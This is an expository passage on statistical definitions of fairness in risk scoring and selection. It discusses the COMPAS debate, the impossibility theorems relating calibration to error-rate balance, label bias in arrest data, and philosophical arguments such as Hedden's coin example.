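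The proof applies to scores produced by any method, including software that uses race, software that does not, methods with a random element, and probabilities a judge estimates unaided. It also applies outside criminal justice. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect estimate of a person's chance of being a carrier must be miscalibrated for at least one sex, or give one sex a higher average estimate among carriers or among non-carriers.

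If the groups have equal base rates, a score that gives everyone the base rate meets the conditions, but it is useless. A more informative score may or may not exist. If the score must treat everyone with the same record alike, deciding whether a more informative one exists is computationally hard in general (NP-complete).

When base rates differ, also requiring equal selection rates creates further conflicts. Scores with the same distribution in both groups have equal averages, so they cannot be calibrated. Equal selection rates and equal error rates can both hold only if the label carries no information about the outcome. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) concludes that an institution that insists on both has to select at random.

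### When the conditions nearly hold

No court needs exact equality, so Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. Suppose each condition holds within a relative error of ε. Then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the average score of reoffenders is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

This guarantee is weak at realistic tolerances. At a tolerance of 1%, f(ε) is about .105. At 5% it is .32, so the theorem places no restriction on two groups whose base rates are within 32 percentage points of each other. Broward County's gap was 12 points, so the approximate theorem rules out nothing there once the tolerance exceeds about 1.2%.

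Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive an exact relation that is more informative. For a calibrated score and groups a and b, let d₁ be the gap between the groups in the average score of reoffenders, and d₀ the same gap for non-reoffenders. Let D be how far reoffenders in group a score above non-reoffenders in group a, on average. Then

(pₐ − p_b) × (1 − D) = p_b × d₁ + (1 − p_b) × d₀.

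The right side is a weighted average of the two gaps. To keep both gaps within five points in Broward County, a calibrated score would need a D of at least .59. Among black and white defendants combined, 62% of those labeled higher-risk reoffended, as did 32% of those labeled low-risk. If we treat the labels as those probabilities, D for black defendants is about .08, so even a score far better than COMPAS would fail this requirement.

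Weakening the calibration requirement does little to avoid the impossibility. In 2024 Stewart and colleagues proved that the theorem still holds if the average score only has to differ from the base rate by the same amount in every group. Matsui Smola and Smola derive this result from the same relation.

### Tests that measure the same way in both groups

Psychometricians proved a related theorem eight years before the COMPAS dispute. Borsboom and colleagues showed that even if a test has measurement invariance, meaning that it measures ability in the same way in both groups, suitable people in the higher-scoring group are more likely to be accepted (the test has higher sensitivity for that group). A larger share of the people accepted from that group are also suitable.

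The theorem also covers rejections, where the test is more accurate for the lower-scoring group. If ability has a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in both groups but different averages, the test rejects a larger share of the unsuitable people in the lower-scoring group (higher specificity). The share of rejected people who are unsuitable is also larger in that group.

COMPAS shows this pattern if we treat the tendency to reoffend as the trait and a higher-risk label as acceptance. Black defendants, the group with the higher base rate, had a lower false negative rate and a higher false positive rate. They also reoffended more often than white defendants with the same label, whether higher risk or low risk. We would expect all four differences from a score that measured the trait in the same way for both races. This does not establish that COMPAS did so, because the outcome in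 the data is arrest, and biased policing could produce similar figures.

Heesen and Romeijn (2023), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, corrected and generalized the 2008 result. For groups that also differ in spread, the original paper got the inequalities for specificity and the accuracy of rejections backwards. In the case it considered, both are higher in the group with the wider spread, whose unsuitable members are less often close to the cutoff. The original paper also set the minimum ability that counts as suitable at zero, supposedly without loss of generality, but when spreads differ, this choice affects which group has the higher values.

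The incompatibility still holds after these corrections, and it does not require bell curves. Heesen and Romeijn assume only that the test is more likely to accept people with more ability and that the distributions are log-concave, a broad family that includes the uniform and exponential distributions.

Measurement invariance also conflicts with Cleary's definition. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1997 proof by Roger Millsap that, apart from some unusual cases, a test cannot both measure ability and predict performance in the same way in two groups that differ in ability. They would give up equal prediction. They point out that adding questions biased against the lower-scoring group can make an overpredicting test satisfy Cleary's definition.

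### What was new in 2016

Much of the algebra was 45 years old. The psychometricians' criteria already satisfied an identity linking Thorndike's ratio to those of Cole and Linn. Applying this identity once to people who reoffend and once to people who do not, then dividing one result by the other, gives Chouldechova's identity.

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem follows from two of Darlington's 1971 formulas. Let G be group membership, Y the outcome and S a calibrated score. Once we know S, group membership adds nothing to the prediction of Y, which is Darlington's version of Cleary's criterion:

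r(G,S) = r(G,Y) / r(S,Y).

If both balance conditions hold, group membership adds nothing to the prediction of S once we know Y, which is Darlington's third definition:

r(G,S) = r(G,Y) × r(S,Y).

Both equations can hold only if

r(G,Y) × (1 − r(S,Y)²) = 0.

So either the outcome is uncorrelated with group, meaning the groups have equal base rates, or the score is perfectly correlated with the outcome. Correlations can mislead when relationships are curved, but both relationships here are linear because a calibrated score equals the expected outcome and the outcome has only two values. The proof therefore doesn't have to assume normal distributions.

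Darlington compared definitions of a fair test but did not prove a theorem about every possible way of assigning probabilities. Kleinberg and colleagues did, and they also proved an approximate version. Chouldechova stated the conflict in terms of the error rates that the public was arguing about, so anyone with ProPublica's table could check it. Both papers showed that Northpointe could not have fixed the problem with better software unless its predictions were close to perfect.

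Kleinberg and colleagues cite none of the 1970s papers. Chouldechova, who was closer to that tradition, called calibration "test fairness" and credited it to psychometrics in the first version of the paper (2016). Heesen and Romeijn describe the 2016 results as a rediscovery, presumably independent, of the problem that Borsboom and colleagues had found. They trace those results to Bayes' theorem and to the neglect of base rates, a familiar error in medicine. Their description fits the general problem, but the 2008 theorem differs from the 2016 results. Its stronger assumptions about the test let it establish which group each error rate will favor.

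### Why calibration is not individual parity

Applying one cutoff to a calibrated score treats people with the same score alike, so calibration partly achieves individual parity. But a calibrated score can still leave out useful information about one group.

Suppose half of the defendants in each of two groups have long criminal records and a 60% chance of reoffending, while the other half have short records and a 20% chance. A court's software uses the records for group A but not for group B, where it gives everyone a score of 40%. The scores are calibrated in both groups, because 40% of group B does reoffend.

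If the court detains everyone with a score above 30%, it detains half of group A and all of group B. It releases a defendant with a short record if he is in group A but jails him if he is in group B, even though its files show the same 20% risk in both cases. Raising the cutoff to 50% would reverse the advantage, because the court would then release everyone in group B, including people with long records. Either cutoff treats people with the same predicted risk differently, yet the scores would pass a calibration check.

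Matsui Smola and Smola prove a general version of this point. Calibration depends only on scores and outcomes, so a score can pass every calibration test for two groups that still differ in information it leaves out. Calibration is also an easy standard to meet. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) note that with enough good data and a flexible model, a score tends to be calibrated within groups without any effort to make it fair. This can happen even if the developer leaves out race, because the other variables may reveal it.

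Individual parity does not require calibration either. COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10, not probabilities, so they cannot be calibrated in Kleinberg and colleagues' sense. Chouldechova's definition requires only that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups. Applying a single cutoff to a score that meets this definition treats people of equal risk equally. Replacing each score with its observed reoffending rate would make the scores meet Kleinberg and colleagues' stricter definition.

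Calibration also differs from predictive parity. Chouldechova stated in the first version of her paper that a calibrated score has the same PPV in both groups, and she corrected this in the 2017 version. The invented employer's four score bands, for example, were equally predictive for both groups, yet hires from group A succeeded more often because more of them came from the top band. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) proposes a way to choose labels that restores predictive parity. If the scores are slightly miscalibrated, the remaining gap between the groups is at most twice the largest calibration error.

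The theorem matters for individual parity because the best predictions a court can make from its information are calibrated. When base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, those predictions must violate at least one balance condition. The court cannot avoid this by discarding information, because the theorem also applies to cruder calibrated scores.

### Relaxed criteria

Some researchers think the theorems matter less in practice than their reputation suggests. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate that two groups could have while differing by no more than a set tolerance. On a grid of whole percentages, the number rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, they found many combinations for groups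 whose base rates were less than 20 points apart.

Broward County's base rates are well within that range. The following figures, which are invented but consistent with those base rates, meet all three requirements within five points:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, of those labeled higher risk (PPV) | 65% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 55% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 22% |
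| Reoffend, of those labeled low risk | 44% | 29% |

In the last row, the difference in base rates reappears in the low-risk label, which Bell and colleagues' three criteria leave out. A judge who knew these figures would have good reason to treat a black defendant with a low-risk label more cautiously than a white one. Broward County would also need to set a higher COMPAS cutoff for black defendants to get near these error rates. Relaxing the criteria can thus reconcile several versions of group parity with one another without reconciling them with individual parity.

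Bell and colleagues also looked for acceptable selections in five real datasets. For employment in New York, grouped by race, they found one no matter what share of people they selected. They found none for a German exam in Ukraine, where rural and urban students' base rates differed by 18 points, or for the Ukrainian exam, where male and female students' base rates differed by only six points but the overall base rate was 7%.

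Their search picked people using the recorded outcomes, though it limited how accurate the selection could be. It can therefore show that an acceptable group of people exists in the data, but not that anyone could have identified them beforehand. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, 2022) avoided this weakness by adjusting a trained model's output. They reduced violations of equal selection rates, equal error rates and predictive parity together, with little loss of performance.

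Another approach keeps calibration exact but requires equal error rates only at the cutoff. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) recounts that in 2021 Reich and Vijaykumar worked out the conditions under which such scores exist. These scores are consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, because groups can have equal error rates at one cutoff and still have different average scores. But if the best available score has unequal error rates at that cutoff, equalizing them without changing the cutoff means using a less informative score, so the court would give up accuracy, and a calibration check would not reveal the loss.

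Matsui Smola and Smola prove a more pessimistic result, that a score can pass any finite list of comparisons between groups and still fail another, as long as the groups' data differ at all. The proof is correct, but in their framework a difference in average age would count as a failure. A court needs a score to pass only the comparisons that matter morally, and there may be only a few.

All these results take the base rates as given, although a rule for punishing people may affect how many of them commit crimes. In a 2020 model by Jung and colleagues, people decide whether to offend partly in response to the rule, and the evidence about offenders and non-offenders is equally reliable in both groups. The rule that minimizes crime then has equal error rates, even if one group offends more. By Chouldechova's identity, this rule still violates predictive parity whenever the groups offend at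 different rates, unless it never punishes an innocent person.

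## Whether equal predictions mean equal cases

The impossibility theorems assume that the recorded outcome is the truth, as most of the psychometricians had. Thorndike's warning that the criterion may be irrelevant, unreliable or biased applies to the theorems too. An irrelevant criterion measures the wrong thing, as when a medical school that wants good doctors selects for first-year grades. An unreliable one contains random error, which weakens predictions without favoring a group. A biased one records the same behavior differently depending on who did it. Bias is the most serious problem for individual parity, because people with equal predictions may then have quite different prospects.

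### Equal offending, unequal arrest

Two hypothetical groups, A and B, each contain 1,000 defendants. In each group, half have a 60% chance of committing another crime and half have a 20% chance. The police arrest 80% of those who reoffend in group A but 50% in group B, perhaps because they patrol group A's neighborhoods more heavily. They never arrest an innocent person.

| Defendants | Chance of offending | Chance of arrest, group A | Chance of arrest, group B |
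|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk half | 60% | 48% | 30% |
| Lower-risk half | 20% | 16% | 10% |

Suppose a court's software learns from arrest records and scores each defendant at exactly the chance of arrest shown in the table, so its scores are perfectly calibrated. If the court detains everyone with a score above 40%, it satisfies individual parity for arrest. But it violates individual parity for crime, because it detains 500 people from group A and nobody from group B, although 500 people in group B are just as likely to offend.

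The usual checks for bias would not reveal this, because they use the same arrest records. They could even make the worse score look better. Software that ignored group membership would give the higher-risk half of both groups a score of 39%, so it would treat equal offenders equally. But 48% of the people with that score in group A would be arrested, compared with 30% in group B, so the score would be biased under Cleary's definition.

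Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, asked how such hidden offending would change the COMPAS figures. They supposed that white defendants had reoffended as often as black defendants and that the police had missed the difference. About 12% of white defendants would then be reoffenders recorded as law-abiding. Under most assumptions about how COMPAS had labeled these hidden reoffenders, the racial gaps in error rates grew, even though the theorems attribute those gaps to unequal base rates and the base rates were now equal.

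Suppose the hidden reoffenders had received higher-risk labels as often as the white reoffenders in ProPublica's table. The false positive rate for white defendants would fall from 23.5% to 16%, while the rate for black defendants would remain 44.8%. Among people labeled higher risk, 77% of white defendants would have reoffended, compared with 63% of black defendants, so Northpointe's defense that the label meant about the same for both races would also fail.

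This calculation assumes that the police caught every black reoffender and arrested no innocent people. *The Fragility of Fairness*, a 2024 paper that recreates the analysis, warns that unrealistic assumptions can make such analyses dangerously misleading. The result shows how much depends on unrecorded crimes, but it is not evidence that white and black defendants in Broward County offended at equal rates.

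### How well arrests track crime

Arrests measure drug crime poorly. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, although black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offenses. Police find many of these offenses by looking for them, so the count depends on where they look. Lower-level offenses make up most arrests, so a score that predicts any new arrest is exposed to this bias.

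Violent crime is different, because victims often report it and police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, studied about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as black or white. The share that led to an arrest was:

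| Offense | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

If these figures are representative, arrest records understate violent crime by black offenders more than by white offenders, the reverse of the pattern for drugs. Much of the difference comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 89% of the recorded offenders in simple assaults were black, and 26% of those assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, 57% of the recorded offenders were black, and 54% of the assaults led to an arrest. Within each area, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less.

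The data leave out unreported crimes and count most Hispanic people as white. They also describe incidents, while a risk score predicts whether a person will be arrested at least once, and the police have several chances to arrest someone who offends repeatedly. Even so, the figures suggest that violent arrests are a better criterion than arrests of all kinds, though still an uneven one. A score trained on arrests would badly underestimate the risk from sex offenders, because only about a quarter of the recorded rapes led to an arrest.

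In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that group parity does less harm than its critics think, because arrest data are weak. Critics say that fairness constraints make risk scores less accurate, so courts release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the scores become less accurate at predicting arrests. The invented example supports them. If the court can detain only 500 people, detaining those with the highest scores prevents 240 future arrests and detains 300 future offenders. Detaining 250 from the higher-risk half of each group prevents only 195 arrests but still detains 300 future offenders.

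Cofone and Khern-am-nuai go too far in saying that, to their knowledge, no evidence supports the presumption that black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. For violent crime, victims' descriptions of offenders roughly match the racial makeup of those arrested, which is some evidence about offending, though not about its causes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also say that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes. If so, it is hard to know whether a particular constraint makes a score better or worse at predicting crime.

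### Biased ratings at work

Supervisors' ratings can be wrong in the same way. Suppose two groups of employees work equally well, but supervisors rate group B 0.3 points too low on a five-point scale. If each extra point on the hiring test predicts a rating 0.02 points higher, group B's regression line is 0.3 points below group A's. An employer who follows Cleary's rule will require applicants from group B to score 15 points higher than equally capable applicants from group A.

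In the employer's data, a common line would overpredict group B's ratings, as researchers have often found for black workers and students. This could mean that the groups perform differently at the same score or that the ratings are biased. A biased test can even pass Cleary's check if the ratings are biased too. If the test in the example also understated the ability of everyone in group B by 15 points, the two errors would cancel and the regression lines would coincide. Hutchinson and Mitchell raise a similar possibility for college admissions, that the SAT is biased but less so than college grades.

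Objective measures of performance, such as units produced or errors made, can help separate these explanations. If the gap between the regression lines shrinks when an employer replaces ratings with output, biased supervisors are a likely cause. If the gap remains, the employer has to look for another cause. But objective measures can also be biased, as when a manager gives one group the worst sales territories.

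### Equal on one set of facts, unequal on another

Even with a perfect criterion, whether applicants have equal predictions depends on what information the institution has. Suppose 400 applicants to a college have the same test score. If the college also asked for their high school grades and whether they had a job while at school, its predictions for them might differ.

| Applicants | Number | Would succeed |
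|---|---|---|
| High grades, had a job | 150 | 90% |
| High grades, no job | 50 | 50% |
| Low grades, had a job | 50 | 70% |
| Low grades, no job | 150 | 30% |

Ruth has high grades and had no job, while Omar has low grades and had one. If the college knows only their test scores, it predicts a 60% chance of success for each. If it also knows their grades, it predicts 80% for Ruth and 40% for Omar. If it knows about the job as well, it predicts 50% for Ruth and 70% for Omar. All three sets of predictions are calibrated, and Mitchell and colleagues note that this kind of reversal can happen whenever a model's inputs change. Individual parity therefore requires the college to treat Ruth and Omar equally, to prefer Ruth, or to prefer Omar, depending on which of these facts it knows.

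A defender of individual parity can reply that the college should use all the relevant information it can get. The third set of predictions is the most accurate and would yield the most successes. But gathering information costs money and reduces privacy, and the law forbids using some of it. If the criterion is biased, more information can also make the predictions worse.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show how this happens with neighborhoods. Suppose people in each of two neighborhoods commit two offenses a year on average, but police make an arrest for half of the offenses in one neighborhood and a quarter in the other. If one person from each neighborhood had two arrests last year, the person from the more heavily policed neighborhood probably committed fewer offenses, because each offense there is more likely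 to lead to an arrest.

A standard model for counts makes this precise. If offenses follow a Poisson distribution, with rates that vary between people according to a gamma distribution with shape 2, we would expect the following next year:

| Person with two past arrests | Expected offenses | Expected arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed neighborhood | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Lightly policed neighborhood | 3.2 | 0.8 |

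Software that uses the neighborhood will predict arrests better but rank these two people in the wrong order for offending. Software that doesn't use it will score them equally, which is closer to the truth. More generally, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, when the prediction is linear in a fact, leaving that fact out improves predictions of behavior if, among people otherwise alike, its associations with arrest and with behavior have opposite signs. If arrests differed from behavior only by random error, more information would generally help.

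To apply this rule, a court has to know how neighborhood relates to offending, which arrest records cannot show. The researchers had data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county but had to simulate offending. Their assumptions about how neighborhood affects behavior determined whether to include it.

Individual parity can survive this objection if it applies to what an institution knows or could reasonably find out. We don't blame an employer for missing what nobody could have known. But then the fairness of a selection depends partly on which information the employer collects, and a rejected applicant can fairly complain about what the employer failed to ask.

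### Dwork and colleagues: a measure of similarity

The computer scientists Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a version of individual parity that does not depend on predicted success. It requires institutions to treat similar people similarly, and it assumes a measure of how far apart any two people are for the task at hand. As a formula:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

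Here d(x, y) is the distance between two people, from 0 to 1, and M(x) gives person x's chance of each outcome. D is the difference between two people's sets of chances. If the only outcomes are admission and rejection, D can be the difference between two applicants' chances of admission. For applicants at a distance of .1, chances of 60% and 65% are acceptable, but 60% and 80% are not. Within this limit, the institution may choose whichever rule serves it best.

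An ordinary cutoff usually breaks this rule because it admits an applicant just above the line and rejects a nearly identical one just below. Dwork and colleagues would require the chance of admission to rise gradually, so a college would have to hold something like a lottery near the line. A lottery with equal chances for everyone also satisfies the rule, as it satisfied Guion's definition.

"Fairness Through Awareness" does not remove the conflict with group parity. It proves that treating similar people similarly guarantees nearly equal selection rates only if the two groups have nearly the same distribution on the chosen measure. Otherwise, the institution needs some preferential treatment to equalize the rates.

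It is also unclear where the measure of similarity would come from. Dwork and colleagues call this one of the most challenging parts of their framework and expect the measure to be only "society's current best approximation to the truth". *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) adds that in many realistic settings the measure will not be a simple function of the data an institution holds about people. Dwork and colleagues want the measure to be public so that regulators and civil rights groups can propose or challenge it.

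Publishing the measure would help, but the two sides disagree mostly about how to define it. If distance means the difference in predicted success, the result is close to individual parity. If a college first adds points to the scores of disadvantaged students, which Dwork and colleagues allow, the same formula supports something close to group parity.

### Friedler and colleagues: what the data conceal

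Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace the choice between individual and group parity to beliefs about measurement. They distinguish the qualities an institution cares about, such as perseverance, from the data it has, such as answers to a questionnaire about perseverance. Under the assumption they call "what you see is what you get", differences in the data closely match real differences between people. Under "we're all equal", the groups have nearly the same distribution of real qualities, so gaps between them in the data come from faulty measurement.

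The first assumption supports treating people with similar data similarly, while the second supports equal selection rates. In the arrest example, a court that detained the higher-scoring half of each group would detain exactly the 1,000 people with a 60% chance of offending. Equal selection rates would then produce individual parity for crime, which would remove the conflict between individual and group parity.

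The truth may lie between the two assumptions. If groups differ somewhat and the data exaggerate the difference, equal selection rates overcorrect, and members of the better-qualified group lose places to less qualified people. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge this. Institutions usually cannot check which assumption is right, because they cannot observe the real qualities directly.

Their account also explains only part of the conflict, because by group parity they mean equal selection rates. In Cole's Case B, the measure of performance is sound, yet individual parity gives capable minority applicants a much smaller chance of admission. People who agree completely about measurement can still disagree about whether that is fair.

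### Binns: the same commitments in two forms

Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the apparent conflict is a misconception. For Binns, the view about what causes a gap between groups is what matters, and either kind of criterion can express either moral view. Suppose a college believes that one group scores lower because of discrimination. It can require equal selection rates, or compare individuals after adding, say, 100 points to each score from that group. If it believes that the gap reflects free choices, it can compare raw scores or require calibration in each group.

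Binns also questions whether individual parity treats people as individuals. The principle "treat like cases alike" leaves open which similarities count. A prediction about someone is a generalization from other people who had the same recorded features, so using it in a sense means judging everyone as a member of a group, though perhaps a very small one.

Binns is right that the labels "individual" and "group" settle little, but the extra 100 points can have two different justifications. If an applicant who took an exam in a second language, one of his examples, will do better in college than the score predicts, adding points makes the prediction more accurate, and a defender of individual parity should welcome it. But a college might also add points because an applicant faced unjust obstacles, even if the original prediction was correct. The college would then prefer someone with worse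 prospects, which is what the defender of individual parity objects to. Binns accepts that the two views of causes conflict, so the disagreement remains, but it is now about causes.

### Do unjust causes call for equal selection rates?

Many people support equal selection rates because they think injustice caused the differences between groups. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) examine this argument in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* and separate two explanations for those differences that Friedler and colleagues combine under "we're all equal". Measurement can misrepresent the abilities people have now, or people born with equal potential can develop different abilities because of bad schools, poverty or discrimination. In the second case, a test that shows a gap in present ability is accurate.

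They then use counterexamples to reject both halves of a natural rule. Under that rule, institutions should equalize selection rates if, and only if, the groups started with equal potential and either faulty measurement or unjust circumstances made their results differ.

In the first example, discrimination forces many mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, so their babies more often develop a painful and life-shortening disorder. A treatment before birth prevents it but causes recurring migraines, and doctors can predict perfectly which babies need it. Injustice has produced a real difference between groups with equal potential, yet equal treatment rates would be absurd because they would leave some babies ill or give others migraines for no reason.

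The example shows that unjust causes are not enough, but it differs from most selection because only people who need the treatment want it, and there is enough for all of them. Most applicants rejected by a college want the place. Hertweck and colleagues reply that attending a university that is too demanding can also harm a student. Cole opposed quotas partly for this reason.

Hertweck and colleagues' second example is a flood in which rescue drones are scarce. A drone is more likely to save someone in the crowded city, where most of one group lives, than in the suburbs, where most of the other lives. This housing pattern is not the result of injustice. Sending drones wherever a rescue is most likely gives the city group ten times the other group's chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for more equal chances, because everyone needs rescue equally, though they would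 balance this against the number of lives saved. They consider this counterexample less conclusive than the first.

The flood example also challenges the premise of individual parity, because a lower chance of rescue does not give someone in the suburbs a weaker claim to be saved. Employers can answer that jobs exist to get work done, so the person likely to do it best has the best claim. A public college would find it harder to give this answer if part of its purpose is to offer capable people a chance. It is harder still for a criminal court, because a defendant's claim to liberty does not come from being useful to the court.

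## What unequal error rates show, and what equalising them costs

ProPublica took the gap in false positive rates as evidence that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. But such a gap can arise even if a court knows every defendant's exact risk and holds everyone to the same standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, conclude from this that error rates are a poor test of fairness.

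### One threshold, unequal error rates

Suppose a court has 100 defendants from each of two groups, and its estimates of their risk are exactly right.

| Chance of reoffending | Group A | Of these, do not reoffend | Group B | Of these, do not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 27 | 60 | 54 |
| 30% | 30 | 21 | 10 | 7 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 70% | 20 | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 100 | 72 |

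If the court detains everyone with at least a 30% chance of reoffending, it detains 37 of the 64 people in group A who would not have reoffended (58%), but only 18 of the 72 in group B (25%). The court treats people with the same risk alike, whichever group they are in. The rates differ mainly because 30 members of group A have a risk of exactly 30%, which is just enough for detention, while most of group B is well below that level.

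Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the level of risk at which the decision changes, and a court that discriminates sets it at different levels for different groups. A false positive rate reflects everyone above the margin, so it also depends on how many people are above it and how risky they are.

Equal false positive rates can also hide a double standard. If the court raised the threshold for group A to 50% and kept group B's at 30%, the false positive rate would be 25% in both groups. But a defendant from group B with a 30% risk would go to jail, while one from group A with the same risk would go home.

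A group's false positive rate can fall even when its members are worse off. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start enforcing low-level drug laws that mostly affect black people. In the example, suppose the police arrest 84 more members of group A for minor drug offenses, and the court releases them all and none reoffends. The court still wrongly detains 37 people, but the number who do not reoffend rises from 64 to 148, so the false positive rate falls from 58% to 25%, the same as the other group's.

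A 2019 Idaho bill, which never became law, would have required pretrial risk scores to have equal error rates across groups. It would have ruled out the court's single threshold in the example, but allowed separate thresholds for each group if the other error rates had also matched.

These examples show that unequal error rates do not prove a double standard. Cole never claimed that they did, so the examples do not refute her objection, which was that capable applicants in different groups had unequal chances of selection, even under a single cutoff. In the court example, people in group A who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to go to jail as such people in group B. The court can reply that it could not distinguish them from people with the same risk who will reoffend. The original dispute over individual and group parity is about whether that reply is good enough, and the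 arithmetic does not settle it.

### Equal rates from a worse score

Corbett-Davies and Goel found that group parity can discourage institutions from improving their predictions for the group that suffers more errors, although one argument for group parity is that it encourages such improvement.

Researchers estimated the risk of arrest for a violent crime among defendants in Broward County. About 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violence. The estimates were about equally informative for both races. A randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time among black defendants and 75% of the time among white defendants. The higher false positive rate for black defendants was therefore not a sign that the court knew less about them.

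Corbett-Davies and Goel then made the score worse for black defendants only. They merged people with low and high risks into ever larger categories and gave everyone in a category its average risk. With the detention threshold fixed at 25%, the false positive rate for black defendants fell. By the time it matched the white rate, the score ranked reoffenders above non-reoffenders only 57% of the time, barely better than chance. Which black defendants were still detained by then depended largely on luck rather than risk.

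This happened because a vaguer score moves everyone toward the group's average, and the average risk of 21% is below the threshold of 25%. At a selective college, a vaguer score has the opposite effect. The college's threshold is usually above the average chance of success, so a vaguer score excludes more capable applicants and violates Cole's criterion by more. Her argument about incentives is therefore sound for a college with few places but can fail for a court that releases most defendants. Requiring equal false negative rates as well would discourage the court from making its score vaguer, because a vague score misses more of the people who reoffend.

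### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks that almost none of the statistical criteria of fairness are necessary for fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he imagines people who each receive a coin at random. The coins have different biases, and each is labelled with its exact chance of landing heads. The people then go at random to room A or room B. The method for predicting who will get heads is to read each label and predict heads if the number is above .5.

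The argument has four steps:

1. If fairness requires a criterion, then no perfectly fair method can violate it.
2. Reading the labels is perfectly fair. It ignores the rooms, uses the one relevant fact about each person, and no other method predicts as well.
3. This method can violate ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, all at once, even when the rooms have equal base rates.
4. Fairness therefore requires none of those ten.

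For the third step, Hedden puts 20 people in each room. Room A has 12 people with coins labeled .75 and eight with coins labeled .125. Room B has ten people with coins labeled .6 and ten with coins labeled .4. Suppose the coins land exactly as often as their labels predict, so that ten people in each room get heads. If we treat a prediction of heads as selection and getting heads as success, all four versions of group parity fail:

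| Criterion | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates: share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Constant ratio: predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Equal opportunity: share of heads people predicted heads | 90% | 60% |
| Equal success among those selected: share of predicted heads who get heads | 75% | 60% |

The false positive rates also differ, at 30% in room A and 40% in room B. Room A contains mostly clear cases, while everyone in room B has a chance of heads close to .5 and is therefore hard to predict. Only calibration holds, because people with the same label have the same chance of heads in either room.

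Hedden argues that even if we attached prizes and penalties to the coin predictions, no one would be treated unfairly because of their room. He is responding to the possible objection that nothing is at stake in predicting coins.

The argument is valid, and the second step is hard to deny for coins, but the conclusion covers only whether a prediction is unfair to people because of their group. Hedden treats whether an institution uses the prediction fairly as a separate question. A court with a fair score might still be right to set different thresholds for different groups, which Hedden lists among the possible remedies for social injustice. The coin case therefore does not support individual parity as a rule for selection. Hedden also accepts that violating one of the ten criteria may be some evidence of unfairness.

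### Do people resemble coins?

Hedden admits that rooms differ from races. Nobody has been oppressed for being in a particular room, and being in room A does not change a person's coin, whereas being black in the United States can affect a person's schooling, income and contact with the police, all of which may enter a prediction.

Hedden offers a second case to address this difference. Real people, whose characteristics partly result from injustice, are assigned to rooms at random, and a calibrated score predicts their behavior. The error rates may again differ between the rooms, but Hedden is right that the score is not unfair to anyone because of their room. Since the rooms are random, however, the case shows only that past injustice does not make a score unfair to a group unrelated to that injustice. It leaves open whether a score is unfair to a group whose members suffered injustice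 because they belonged to it.

Hedden would probably attribute that unfairness to society rather than to the score, and suggests remedies such as reparations or changes to taxes and criminal justice. Similarly, if a charge for driving at rush hour burdens poor commuters, a city can keep the charge and cut their taxes instead of complicating the charge with exemptions. But Hedden accepts that better remedies may be politically impossible, and that an institution may then have good reason to change a fair algorithm.

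Another difference is that no further information would help predict how a coin labeled .6 will land, whereas an applicant with a 60% chance of success may be hard to predict just because the college considered only test scores. If one group contains many such applicants, the college may be partly responsible for its own uncertainty, as Cole argued about institutions that use a poor predictor.

*People are not coins*, a reply to Hedden, accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every automated decision system. But it denies that his argument covers most systems now in use, and holds that the criteria may be necessary for some of the most common ones.

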